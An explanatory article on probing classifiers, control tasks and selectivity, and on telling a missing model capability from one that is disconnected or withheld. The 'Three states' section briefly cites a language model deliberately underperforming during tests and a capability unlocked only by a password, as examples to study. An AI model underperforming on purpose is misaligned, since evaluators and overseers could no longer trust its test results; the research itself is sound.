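# Probe control tasks, and how to tell a missing model capability from a misaligned one

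## What is a probe, and what do "absent" and "misaligned" mean for a capability?

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from the internal activity of a neural network, such as whether a word is a noun or a sentence is in the past tense. Researchers use probes to find out what a network has learned in training. They also use them to investigate whether a network that fails a test lacks the skill or has it but does not show it. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) names two 2015 studies as perhaps the first of the kind. Both used classifiers trained on word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

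### Layers, representations and the readout

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function's outputs on a set of examples come close to the desired ones. The function is made up of layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies and adds according to its weights, usually applies a simple non-linear step, and passes on a new vector. The vector a layer produces for an input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. The last part of the network, the readout, turns the final representation into an output, such as a label in an image classifier or a probability for each possible next word or word fragment in a language model.

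Engineers often change a network after its first training. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller and usually narrower set of examples. Merging, in its simplest form, combines the weights of two or more trained models of the same design (the parents), for instance by averaging, with no further training. Either can make a model fail at something that it, or one of its parents, used to do well.

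### How a probe works

The researcher freezes the network, runs labelled inputs through it, and records the representation h of each input at one chosen layer. She then trains a separate classifier, the probe, to predict the label from h, and scores it on held-out inputs. The label need not relate to the network's own task. In Belinkov's example, the probe predicts parts of speech from the representations of a network that classifies texts by sentiment.

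A linear probe computes softmax(Ah + b) from a representation h. The matrix A has one row of weights per label, so Ah gives each label a score that is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. The vector b adds a fixed offset to each score, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one and can be read as probabilities. Training adjusts only A and b. With two labels, the probe divides the space of representations with a flat boundary.

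A non-linear probe has one or more hidden layers between h and the scores, so it can draw curved or broken boundaries. Suppose a property holds exactly when one of two numbers in h is high and the other is low. No weighted sum of the two separates those cases from the rest, so a linear probe on those two numbers fails, but a probe with one hidden layer can succeed.

A probe measures how easily a classifier of a stated kind can read a property from a layer, rather than whether the information is present there. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion. The raw bytes of the image file contain all the information in the picture, but a person reading a printout of them could not quickly tell that it shows a lion. A network's layers can lose or rearrange information about the input but cannot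 add any. Yet in a 50-layer image classifier, linear probes got 99 per cent of the test images wrong at the input and 31 per cent wrong at the last block. The last block can hold no more information about the picture than the input does, so the probes improved because the layers had made the class easier for a linear classifier to read.

### Two inferences that are not automatic

Researchers infer from such results that a model represents a property when a probe for it succeeds, and that a model lacks a capability when it fails a task that requires it.

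A probe is trained on labelled examples to predict something from a network's internal representation. It may learn the task itself, or memorise answers, with little help from the representation, so a high score is weak evidence of what the representation contains. A high score also doesn't show that the network has learned anything. Alain and Bengio tested probes on a small network for handwritten digits. A probe on the raw pixels got about 8 per cent of the test digits wrong. On the network's layers, the error fell to about 2 per cent before the network had been trained, when all its weights were still random.

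Researchers can't tell from a probe's score alone whether it is high or low, as Belinkov illustrates with a hypothetical score of 87.8. They therefore compare it with a baseline, such as the probe's score on a control task, where the labels are random and only memorising helps. Even if the probe does well in this comparison, it is trained separately from the network, so the network may not use the information the probe reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, mentions leftover information from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

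The second inference, from failing a test to lacking the capability, can be wrong. For example, psychologists test whether a small child understands that another person can believe something untrue. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a child may fail because the wording of the question confused her. Since the 1960s, linguists have distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, which is how that capacity is exercised on a particular occasion, under that occasion's constraints.

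When researchers asked language models directly whether a sentence was grammatical, the answers were near chance and leaned towards "yes". Models came much closer to human judgement when researchers gave them pairs of sentences that differed in one small respect and checked which sentence the model rated as more probable. A comparison of both methods on the same pairs found that models further trained for chat keep grammatical knowledge that they fail to state in chat. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reviews these results and notes that this work covers only English.

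A failed probe, like a failed answer, does not establish that a capability is missing. Low accuracy may mean that the property is missing, or only that the probe is too simple to find it. Barez and colleagues list "not encoded" among the conclusions not to draw from low probe accuracy.

### Three states behind a failed test

Suppose a classifier sorts e-mail into spam and ordinary mail, and its final representation has only two numbers. The readout uses the first number and labels an e-mail spam if it is positive. If the classifier fails a test, at least three different states could explain the failure.

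If neither number differs between spam and ordinary mail, and nothing the testers try brings out the skill, the skill is an *absent capability*. This means that a stated set of tests, with a stated budget of data and training, fails to bring it out.

Further training may instead have moved the difference from the first number to the second. The representation contains everything the right answer requires, but the readout still uses the first number and gets the answer wrong. This is *readout misalignment*. It is a realistic possibility because the directions in which a network represents features can rotate during fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues warn that current comparison methods cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning introduced from one that it only rotated.

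Finally, the representation and readout may still fit each other, but the classifier may give wrong answers whenever some extra condition holds, such as when a header marks the message as part of a test. This is a *withheld capability*, a skill that the model can exercise but does not show under the test conditions. A language model that deliberately underperforms would be one example.

In their pure forms, the three states predict different results:

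| State | The model's own output | A fresh probe | Brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent capability | Wrong under every condition within the budget | No better than its controls | Slow gains, like those of a comparable model that never had the skill |
| Readout misalignment | Wrong, and a change of prompt helps little | Right, well above its controls | Fast recovery, even when only the readout changes |
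| Withheld capability | Wrong in the test, right under some other conditions | Usually right | Usually fast recovery |

A probe can help to distinguish an absent capability from readout misalignment or a withheld capability, but it does little to tell those two apart. For that, testers have to vary the conditions and see whether the model's own answers change. The probe column also applies only to skills that come down to predicting a label. A probe can't detect the ability to write a proof in this way. At most, it can find some of the information that ability requires, such as whether a given step is valid. Real models may also mix the states, with part of a skill absent and the rest poorly connected to the output.

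### The Codex definition

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) makes an early distinction between lacking a skill and not using it. The paper, which describes Codex, a language model that OpenAI trained to write computer programs, calls a system misaligned if people want it to do some task X and it is "capable" of X but "chooses" not to do it. It calls a system that fails because it lacks the ability "just incompetent".

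The quotation marks around "chooses" are in the original, and an appendix replaces the word with testable conditions. A model counts as capable of X if testers can get it to do X through prompting, fine-tuning on far less data than its original training used, "model surgery" or a similar technique. The technique must draw on what is latent in the model and add nothing new. A model also counts as capable of X if it is capable of another task Y that the testers know requires X. A model is misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, although it is capable of both outputting A and distinguishing situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. The two conditions for capability are only sufficient, so a model that meets neither may still have the skill.

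Chen and colleagues applied this to buggy code. They wrote a subtly buggy solution to each of 30 programming problems. They gave Codex 158 problems, each preceded by three worked examples that were either all correct or all buggy. Codex wrote worse programs after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped a little but did not close the gap.

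The same model did better after clean examples, so it could write better code in at least some conditions. That half of the argument looks solid. The other half is weaker, because Chen and colleagues assumed that Codex could tell when a user wants correct code. They supposed that a little fine-tuning would easily teach it to detect the instruction, but did not try it. They also raise the objection that buggy prompts might be so unlike the training data that the model really cannot write good code after them. They think this is unlikely to matter much, because the public code in the training data contains plenty of such bugs.

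It is hard to tell from a model's outputs whether it does X as a step in a second task Y. A shopkeeper, for example, can give correct change without subtracting, by counting up from the price to the banknote. Showing that a model does X on the way to Y therefore requires evidence about its internal workings. A model that does compute X internally may also have no way to output the result, which is close to what readout misalignment means.

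The fine-tuning definition has a different problem: it relies on the distinction between "latent" and "new" capabilities, which is more or less what it was meant to supply. It uses the amount of fine-tuning data as a proxy for that distinction, but it doesn't settle how much less data than the original training is little enough. A language model's original training is so large that a tiny fraction of that amount could still teach a capability from scratch.

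### Why "absent" needs a budget

Researchers who find no sign of a skill should therefore report only that the model did not show it in their tests, and specify how many attempts they allowed, how much they retrained the model and what kind of access they had.

Whether a capability counts as absent depends partly on how many attempts the model gets. If a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates accuracy, the average success rate in a single attempt, from capability, the average chance of success within k attempts. It treats a problem as within a model's range if p exceeds a small threshold, typically between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) bases its threshold on a run of 128 attempts without a success.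 A model with success rate p fails all 128 with probability (1 − p)^128, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/128, or 2.3 per cent. Zero successes is thus compatible with a true rate of up to about that level, and the paper treats lower rates as practically zero.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts. It has about a 28 per cent chance of failing all 128 attempts, but will almost certainly succeed at least once in a thousand. The same model lacks the capability under the 2.3 per cent threshold and has it under a threshold of 1 in 1,000.

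Retraining on ten examples may not restore a skill that is intact but disconnected, and retraining on a hundred thousand may teach the skill to a model that never had it. In either case, the final score means little unless the testers give the same retraining to a comparable model that never learned the task.

Some tests need access to more than the model's text. A language model without chat training may be unable to answer in the format a false-belief test requires, but *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that it may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to alternative completions. A tester who sees only the text cannot compare those probabilities, let alone train a probe.

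In one strict case, more attempts or different prompts make no difference. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that if a model cannot tell two inputs apart, and no response is correct for both, then it must answer at least one of them wrongly. A model that can tell the inputs apart may still answer both wrongly, or not use the difference at all. The result holds only for the model as it stands, since retraining may teach it the distinction. It is also hard to apply to a large network, where two different inputs rarely produce exactly the same vector, so in practice one has to ask whether a given readout can use a very small difference.

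### Three uses of "misaligned"

Readout misalignment means that two parts of a network have become incompatible, much as a key stops working after someone changes the lock. It does not involve aims, unlike the misalignment discussed in most writing on AI safety, where a misaligned system has harmful aims, or at least unintended ones.

In the Codex sense, a model is misaligned when it can do what its user wants but does something else, which also requires no ill will. Codex continues buggy code with buggy code because its training rewarded text that resembles its training data. Read literally, the Codex conditions would even cover some cases of readout misalignment, since a small repair to the output layer restores the skill and so counts as proof of capability. A capability can also be withheld for harmless reasons, as when a developer trains a model to answer a dangerous kind of question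 only if the prompt contains a password.

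## How do control tasks and selectivity work?

A control task measures how well a probe can score by memorising alone. The researcher keeps the inputs and the label set of the real task, replaces the correct labels with random ones, and trains the probe again. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks and selectivity in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, or labelling each word in a text as a noun, verb, adjective and so on.

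### Why memorising works so well

Most English words have the same part-of-speech tag nearly every time they occur. A lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag, ignoring the rest of the sentence, is right for 89.9 per cent of the words in the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles with hand-checked tags. A probe that can identify each word can therefore reach about 90 per cent, even if the network has learned nothing about parts of speech.

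Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, used that lookup table as one baseline and an untrained network as another. They trained LSTMs (networks that read a sentence word by word and carry a running state along) on several tasks, including translation and next-word prediction. They then trained probes with 1,000 hidden units on these networks, and also on an LSTM whose weights were still random. With all the labelled sentences available to the probe, the untrained network came within about three points of the best language model. The gap widened sharply when they gave the probe less data:

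| Labelled data for the probe | Lookup table | Untrained network, first layer | Language model, better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| 10 per cent | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| 1 per cent | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of training data memorises combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. A network with random weights would make this easy, because it mixes its input words together while losing little information about them. To check, they trained classifiers to identify a nearby word from a single representation, choosing among about 1,000 candidates. The classifiers were more accurate with the untrained networks than with any trained one. Because the trained networks were worse for identifying nearby words but better for tagging, Zhang and Bowman concluded that these networks had learned some real grammar.

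This is good evidence about the networks, but it doesn't show how much of the language model's 96.9 per cent a probe could have reached by memorising, because an untrained baseline uses a different network for the same task. A control task keeps the network and changes the labels, so it tests how well the probe can memorise using the representations under study.

### Building the control task

Hewitt and Liang rely on a distinction between word types and word tokens. A type is a distinct word and a token is one occurrence of it, so "the dog saw the cat" has five tokens and four types. They build the control task for part-of-speech tagging in four steps:

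1. List every word type v in the text.
2. For each type, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, independently of all other types. Call it C(v). Hewitt and Liang draw tags in proportion to their frequency in the real text, so that both tasks have a similar mix of labels. They add that the exact distribution isn't crucial.
3. Give every token the tag of its type, whatever the sentence. A sentence with the words x₁, x₂, …, x_T gets the labels C(x₁), C(x₂), …, C(x_T).
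4. Train a fresh probe of the same kind on the same frozen representations with these labels, and score it on held-out text.

Control labels have to be assigned at random because a network can't have learned a random assignment in advance, but it might already represent a more regular one. If the labels followed word endings, for example, a probe could do well by reading word endings from the representation, and its score would no longer measure memorisation.

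But the labels also need structure, meaning that each word type keeps the same label throughout. If every token had its own random label, nothing a probe learned in training would help on the test text, and every probe would score at chance, however many words it could memorise. With one label per type, a probe can apply the labels it has memorised to the same words in new sentences.

A probe can achieve high control accuracy only if it has enough capacity to memorize an arbitrary label for each word and can identify the word from its representation. Low control accuracy can therefore mean that the probe is small or that word identity is hard to read from that layer.

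Even a perfect memoriser has a ceiling. If a share s of the test tokens belong to types that occurred in training, and guessing gets a share c of the others right, the best expected accuracy is

s + (1 − s) × c.

Some researchers avoid the problem by reducing s to zero. For example, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) probes language models for the number of characters in a word and keeps every training word out of the test set, so memorising labels doesn't help the probe on the test.

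The original construction remains in use. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) applies it to checkpoints of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and extends the idea of a type to pairs and triples of words where the task requires it. The labels can also depend on something other than the word. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns them by position in a chain of reasoning.

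### An example with five words

An imaginary language has five word types and three tags. The test text is "the dogs walk", "the cats sleep", "the walk" and "dogs sleep", ten tokens in total.

| Word type | Test tokens | Real tag | Control label |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 3 | determiner | noun |
| dogs | 2 | noun | verb |
| cats | 1 | noun | determiner |
| sleep | 2 | verb | determiner |
| walk | 2 | verb once, noun once | noun |

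The training text has the same words in similar proportions, except that "cats" never occurs. Noun is the most common tag, at 40 per cent, and "walk" is a verb slightly more often than a noun.

The first probe works as a lookup table. On the real task it gets "the", "dogs" and "sleep" right every time. It calls "walk" a verb, which is right once and wrong once. It has never seen "cats", guesses the most common tag, and happens to be right, so it scores 9 out of 10. On the control task it has memorised four of the five labels and gets all nine of their tokens right. It guesses "noun" for "cats" and misses. That is 9 out of 10 again, and its selectivity is 90 − 90 = 0 points. (The ceiling here is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 94 per cent, averaged over many random draws.)

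The second probe reads the part of speech from the representation and can't store anything about individual words. It gets all ten tokens right on the real task. On the control task, it can learn only one answer per part of speech. Its best answers are "noun" for determiners, "verb" for nouns and "determiner" for verbs. These are right for "the", "dogs" and "sleep" but wrong for "cats" and both uses of "walk", so it scores 7 out of 10. Its selectivity is 100 − 70 = 30 points. In a vocabulary of thousands of words, one answer per part of speech would be right for a much smaller share of the control task's tokens, so the selectivity would be higher.

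### A control for sentence structure

Hewitt and Liang built a second control task, for dependency edges. In a dependency analysis, each word except the root attaches to another word, its parent. In "the dogs sleep", "the" attaches to "dogs" and "dogs" attaches to "sleep". The probe has to predict the position of each word's parent in the sentence.

To make the control labels, Hewitt and Liang draw one of three behaviours for each word type, with equal probability. A word of that type always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. These behaviours work in sentences of any length, whereas a word type assigned to position 12 would have no valid answer in a sentence of eight words. The edges these behaviours produce usually don't form a tree, but this doesn't matter because the real task also scores each edge separately.

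The simplest probe for this task is bilinear. It scores each candidate parent by multiplying the word's representation, a single weight matrix, and the candidate's representation, then picks the candidate with the highest score.

### Similar accuracy, very different selectivity

The experiments used ELMo, a 2018 language model with two LSTM layers on top of word vectors that it builds from letters. On its first layer, the part-of-speech probes differed by at most 0.3 points in accuracy on the real task, and by almost 30 points on the control task:

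| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

(A rank of 10 means that the probe has to squeeze the representation through ten numbers before it scores the tags.)

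Replacing the linear probe with one that has 1,000 hidden units raises tagging accuracy by 0.1 points, to 97.3 per cent, and control task accuracy by 21.6 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the larger probe's own capacity may explain its small gain in tagging. Its selectivity of 4.5 means that a probe of this kind could have memorised a great deal, not that it did, so we can't conclude that only 4.5 points of its tagging accuracy come from the representation. The linear probe can also memorise, since it got 71.2 per cent of the control task's arbitrary labels right.

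Hewitt and Liang also trained ten probes of each kind and found that the two kinds made different mistakes. The non-linear probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", but they often tagged singular names ending in -s, such as "Dataproducts", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that these probes pick up signs of a plural and signs of a proper name separately and combine them, which a linear probe is less able to do. If so, the probe's output reflects a distinction that the network may never have made.

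On dependency edges, the default bilinear probe scored 89.0 on the real task and 82.4 on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 and 93.0, a selectivity of −0.7, so it memorised the control's three arbitrary behaviours more accurately than it found words' real parents. In Hewitt and Liang's table, the bilinear probe with dropout has a selectivity of 16.7 (90.4 minus 73.7), but their text attributes that figure to the default bilinear probe. The default bilinear probe is still more selective than the probe with one hidden layer, but by much less than the text suggests.

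### Which restrictions helped

Researchers commonly constrain a probe to prevent overfitting, where it does well on its training examples but worse on new ones. This does not necessarily make the probe selective, because a label memorised for a word also works when that word appears in new sentences.

The most popular way to restrain a probe was dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. With 40 per cent dropout, the selectivity of the part-of-speech probe fell from 4.5 to 4.1 with one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 with two. Dropout did help the linear and bilinear probes, which were already more selective.

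Using fewer hidden units worked much better, as the drop from 1,000 to 10 shows. So did weight decay, a penalty on large weights, particularly for dependency edges. There it raised the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2, though accuracy fell from 92.3 to 90.5. Training on fewer sentences helped with parts of speech, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of exceptions, but it lowered accuracy too much for dependency edges. Stopping training early had little effect on part-of-speech probes and some effect on the non-linear dependency probes. None of these methods worked across a broad range of settings, so finding a selective non-linear probe took some searching.

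A linear probe avoids the search, but it can miss information. Even when tuned for selectivity, the dependency probe with two hidden layers reached 92.8 per cent accuracy, against 91.0 for the bilinear one. Hewitt and Liang take this to mean that ELMo holds some information about sentence structure that a bilinear probe can't extract.

The training schedule also matters. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) tested a probe with a non-linear step on RoBERTa, a later language model. It scored 96 per cent on parts of speech and 63 per cent on the control, for a selectivity of 33, as high as Hewitt and Liang's best linear probe. However, they stopped the control training after as many steps as the real task had needed, and an arbitrary list may well take longer to learn than a rule. They also used 17 tags instead of 45. Because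 of these differences, the two selectivity scores aren't directly comparable.

### Does the first layer know more grammar than the second?

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. This suggested that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers with an untrained baseline, an LSTM with random weights that runs on ELMo's trained word vectors. The control accuracies in the table below are the part-of-speech accuracies they report minus the selectivities.

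| Representation | Linear probe: accuracy / control / selectivity | One hidden layer: accuracy / control / selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 / 75.7 / 20.6 | 97.1 / 95.5 / 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 / 71.2 / 26.0 | 97.3 / 92.8 / 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 / 65.2 / 31.4 | 97.0 / 88.2 / 8.8 |

With the linear probe, the first layer scores 0.6 points higher on accuracy but 5.4 points lower on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang explain that its small lead in tagging may come from easier access to the word's identity, and not from a better representation of parts of speech. Knowing the word helps a great deal in guessing its tag. The first layer is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can identify the word more easily there, as the higher control accuracy shows.

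Results from later models support the premise. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 language models, the largest with eight billion weights, for a word's dictionary form and its grammatical form, such as plural or past tense. The probes could read the dictionary form easily in early layers but less easily in later ones, while the grammatical form stayed readable throughout. Li and Subramani caution that part of this difference may arise because there are far more dictionary forms than grammatical ones to choose from, which makes the task harder.

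The conclusion is less secure, because a control score measures what a probe can memorise when it has nothing else to use, not what it relied on when real tags were available. The second layer might make both parts of speech and word identities slightly harder to read, in which case the first layer is the better place to look for parts of speech.

The gap between layers may also come from the network's design. Zhang and Bowman found that the first layer beat the second even in untrained LSTMs, by 93.7 to 90.5, so such a gap can arise without learning. They also found that the first layer carries more information about a word's immediate neighbours. Neighbours help with tagging ("walk" after "the" is a noun), but the control labels depend only on the word itself. If a probe memorises pairs of neighbouring words, selectivity won't show it.

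In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a Stanford NLP blog post about the paper, Hewitt writes that the result doesn't confirm the word-identity hypothesis and "merely reopens the question". Selectivity for the bilinear dependency probe is higher on the first layer (6.7) than on the second (6.2), so the paper also overstates the pattern when it calls the second layer more selective for every probe.

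The comparison with the untrained network is more convincing. With one hidden layer, the probe tags parts of speech about as accurately from ELMo's second layer (97.0) as from random weights (97.1), but word identities are much harder to read from the second layer. The probe must therefore be using other information from that layer, most likely something ELMo learned in training, which accuracy alone doesn't reveal. Easier access to neighbouring words can't explain the result, since untrained LSTMs carried those words better. The scores with 1 per cent of the labels, where Zhang and Bowman's untrained network fell 20 points behind, also suggest that training matters.

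### Ratio or difference

Selectivity needs accuracies, but some probes predict a quantity and have only an average error. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict a city's latitude and longitude from a language model's representation of its name, and measured the error in kilometres. For the control they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, ten times over, and averaged the errors. They then computed the probe error reduction:

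probe error reduction = 1 − (task error / control error).

This score is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for a probe that does equally well on real and shuffled data, and negative for one that does worse on real data. When predicting city coordinates, non-linear probes scored 0.42 on GPT-2 and 0.67 on Word2Vec, an older and much simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector.

The formula also works for classification, with the share of wrong answers as the error. Selectivity is then the control error minus the task error, and probe error reduction is that difference divided by the control error. The same selectivity therefore gives a larger probe error reduction when the control error is smaller.

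As a result, the two measures can rank probes differently. Hewitt and Liang's default bilinear probe for dependency edges has a task error of 11.0 per cent and a control error of 17.6 per cent, so its selectivity is 6.6 and its probe error reduction is 1 − 11.0/17.6 = 0.375. The probe with one hidden layer and weight decay has errors of 9.5 and 15.7 per cent. Its selectivity is lower, at 6.2, but its probe error reduction is higher, at 1 − 9.5/15.7 = 0.395. Neither ranking is the correct one, so it is safer to look at the task and control accuracies themselves.

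The choice of measure also affects the comparison of ELMo's layers. With the linear probe, the second layer leads by 5.4 points in selectivity, but the two layers tie on probe error reduction at about 0.90 (1 − 2.8/28.8 for the first layer and 1 − 3.4/34.8 for the second). With a probe that has one hidden layer, the second layer leads on both measures, with a probe error reduction of 0.75 compared with 0.63 for the first.

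## What does selectivity leave unsettled, and what do rival measures add?

A researcher who chooses probes for their selectivity rejects those that memorise well, even when they are more accurate. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that she should instead use the most accurate probe she can train. Their argument also implies that there is little point in asking whether a network's representations contain information about grammar, because the answer is known in advance.

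### The argument for the strongest probe

The argument uses some information theory. The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about a label T, measured in bits. Four equally likely tags, for example, have an entropy of two bits. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the representation R. The mutual information I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) is the amount by which knowing R reduces the uncertainty. The argument then has four steps:

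1. Probing is an attempt to measure I(T; R).
2. The network computes R from the sentence S, and computation cannot add information about T that S lacks. So I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). This is the data-processing inequality.
3. No two sentences produce exactly the same representations. Someone with unlimited computing power could therefore work back from R to S, and by the same inequality I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R).
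4. The two quantities are therefore equal, and the representations hold exactly as much information about T as the sentence does.

The case for strong probes is that they give tighter lower bounds on the mutual information between a representation R and the task labels T. A probe's loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gives to the right label. The expected loss can't be lower than H(T | R), the entropy of the labels given the representation, so H(T) minus the expected loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding it.

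The third step was an assumption in 2020, which Pimentel and colleagues defended by arguing that there are far more possible vectors than sentences, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to share one. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved it for transformer language models, the kind in general use today. They found no two inputs with the same representation in billions of tests on six models, and wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from a model's activations. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that the models are invertible only for a restricted set of inputs, since several of their operations can map different vectors to the same result.

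The proof also covers networks with random weights, so mutual information can't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the model's output, the full set of next-word probabilities. If that is right, even a model that answers every question wrongly has all the information in the question in its output probabilities, so mutual information could never show that a model lacks anything.

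Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the mathematics but reject the premise that probing should measure mutual information. If a program gives every sentence its own serial number, those numbers have the same mutual information with any label as the representations of BERT, a 2018 language model trained to fill in missing words, but they are far less useful for predicting the label. On this view, probing should measure how easy it is to extract the label.

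I think this reply is right, and Pimentel and colleagues concede much of it. They accept that BERT may make grammatical information easier to extract, but they object that nobody had properly defined ease of extraction and recommend that future work do so.

Causal abstraction has the same problem as unlimited probes. It tests whether a network carries out a given algorithm by intervening on the network's internal states. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm fits any network if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complex. In its experiments, even networks with random weights matched the algorithms almost perfectly.

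### Control functions and information gain

Pimentel and colleagues also proposed an alternative to control tasks. A control task keeps the representation and replaces the labels, whereas a control function c keeps the labels and removes information from the representation. Their main control function replaces each word's representation with a fixed vector for that word, whatever the sentence. The information gain is

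gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

It measures how much the representation tells us about the label beyond what the word alone does. To estimate each entropy, they trained 50 probes, chose the best one on validation data and took its loss on the test set. The fixed vectors came from fastText, a method that learns one vector per word. The results for part-of-speech tags in three of their 11 languages, in bits, were:

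| Language | H(T) | Loss with BERT | Loss with fastText | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

The gain was positive in only five languages and never exceeded 9 per cent of H(T). In the other six it was zero or negative. A true gain can't be negative, because a perfect probe could identify the word from BERT's representation, look up its fastText vector and do at least as well as a probe given that vector. As Pimentel and colleagues explain, the actual probes couldn't learn to do this from a limited training set. So even their strongest probes were partly measuring how easy the information was to extract.

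There are two further objections to control tasks. One is that control labels are unlike real language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same label in a control task. The other is that memorising is part of knowing a language, so there is no reason to prefer probes that are bad at it. The first objection seems fair. The second confuses what the probe memorises with what the network has learned. A probe that memorises tags gets them from the labelled examples, so the memorised tags are not evidence of what the network learned.

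Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, try to reconcile the two methods. They write the probe's loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + D,

where D is the amount by which the probe falls short of the best possible predictor. A low loss, they say, can come from a representation rich in information or from a probe that has learned the task well, so Hewitt and Liang were right to distinguish the two. But D can't be negative, so a good probe can't make up for missing information. With I(T; R) = 0, the expected loss is at least H(T), however good the probe is. D explains why two probes differ on the same representation, but it doesn't separate the network's knowledge from the probe's.

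Zhu and Rudzicz also show that selectivity has an error of the same form as information gain if it is measured by loss instead of accuracy. If the randomisation is perfect, the two errors differ only by irrelevant terms. The derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks don't meet this assumption, because every word type keeps its label and a probe can often identify the word from its representation.

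The experiments don't show close agreement between selectivity and information gain either. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with over 10,000 different settings and ranked them by each measure. They report that the two "highly agree", but the rank correlations were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. They argue that these are about as high as the correlations between accuracy and loss within a single control method, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. I think this shows that none of these measures agree much. Selectivity and information gain do support some of the same rules of thumb, such as using a little weight decay.

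### Control accuracy depends on the representation

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a more direct problem with selectivity. Their probe has no separate classifier. They put a trainable prefix, equivalent to 200 extra tokens, in front of the input to GPT-2 and train it so that the model predicts the part-of-speech tag as its next token. GPT-2's own weights stay fixed. They compared this probe with two ordinary ones, on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights:

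| Probe | Trained GPT-2: real / control / selectivity | Random GPT-2: real / control / selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.28 / 74.48 / 19.80 | 13.14 / 7.66 / 5.48 |
| Non-linear classifier | 94.01 / 69.58 / 24.43 | 47.89 / 45.71 / 2.18 |
| Linear classifier | 89.56 / 48.75 / 40.81 | 38.84 / 35.76 / 3.08 |

On the trained model, the prefix is the least selective of the three probes. Yet on the random model it barely beats a classifier that always guesses the most common tag (12.58 per cent), which suggests that it learns the least on its own. The two baselines therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which probe to trust.

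Li and colleagues trace the contradiction to a premise of control tasks, that the probe alone is responsible for its control accuracy because the representation can't encode random labels. Control accuracy should then be similar on any representation, but it fell from 74.48 to 7.66 per cent. Memorising the labels also depends on how easily the probe can identify the words.

Hewitt and Liang had relied on this dependence when they compared ELMo's layers, so the finding doesn't refute all uses of selectivity. Comparing two ordinary probes on one frozen representation is still reasonable. Comparisons between networks are harder to interpret, because a difference in selectivity may only mean that words are easier to identify in one network than in the other.

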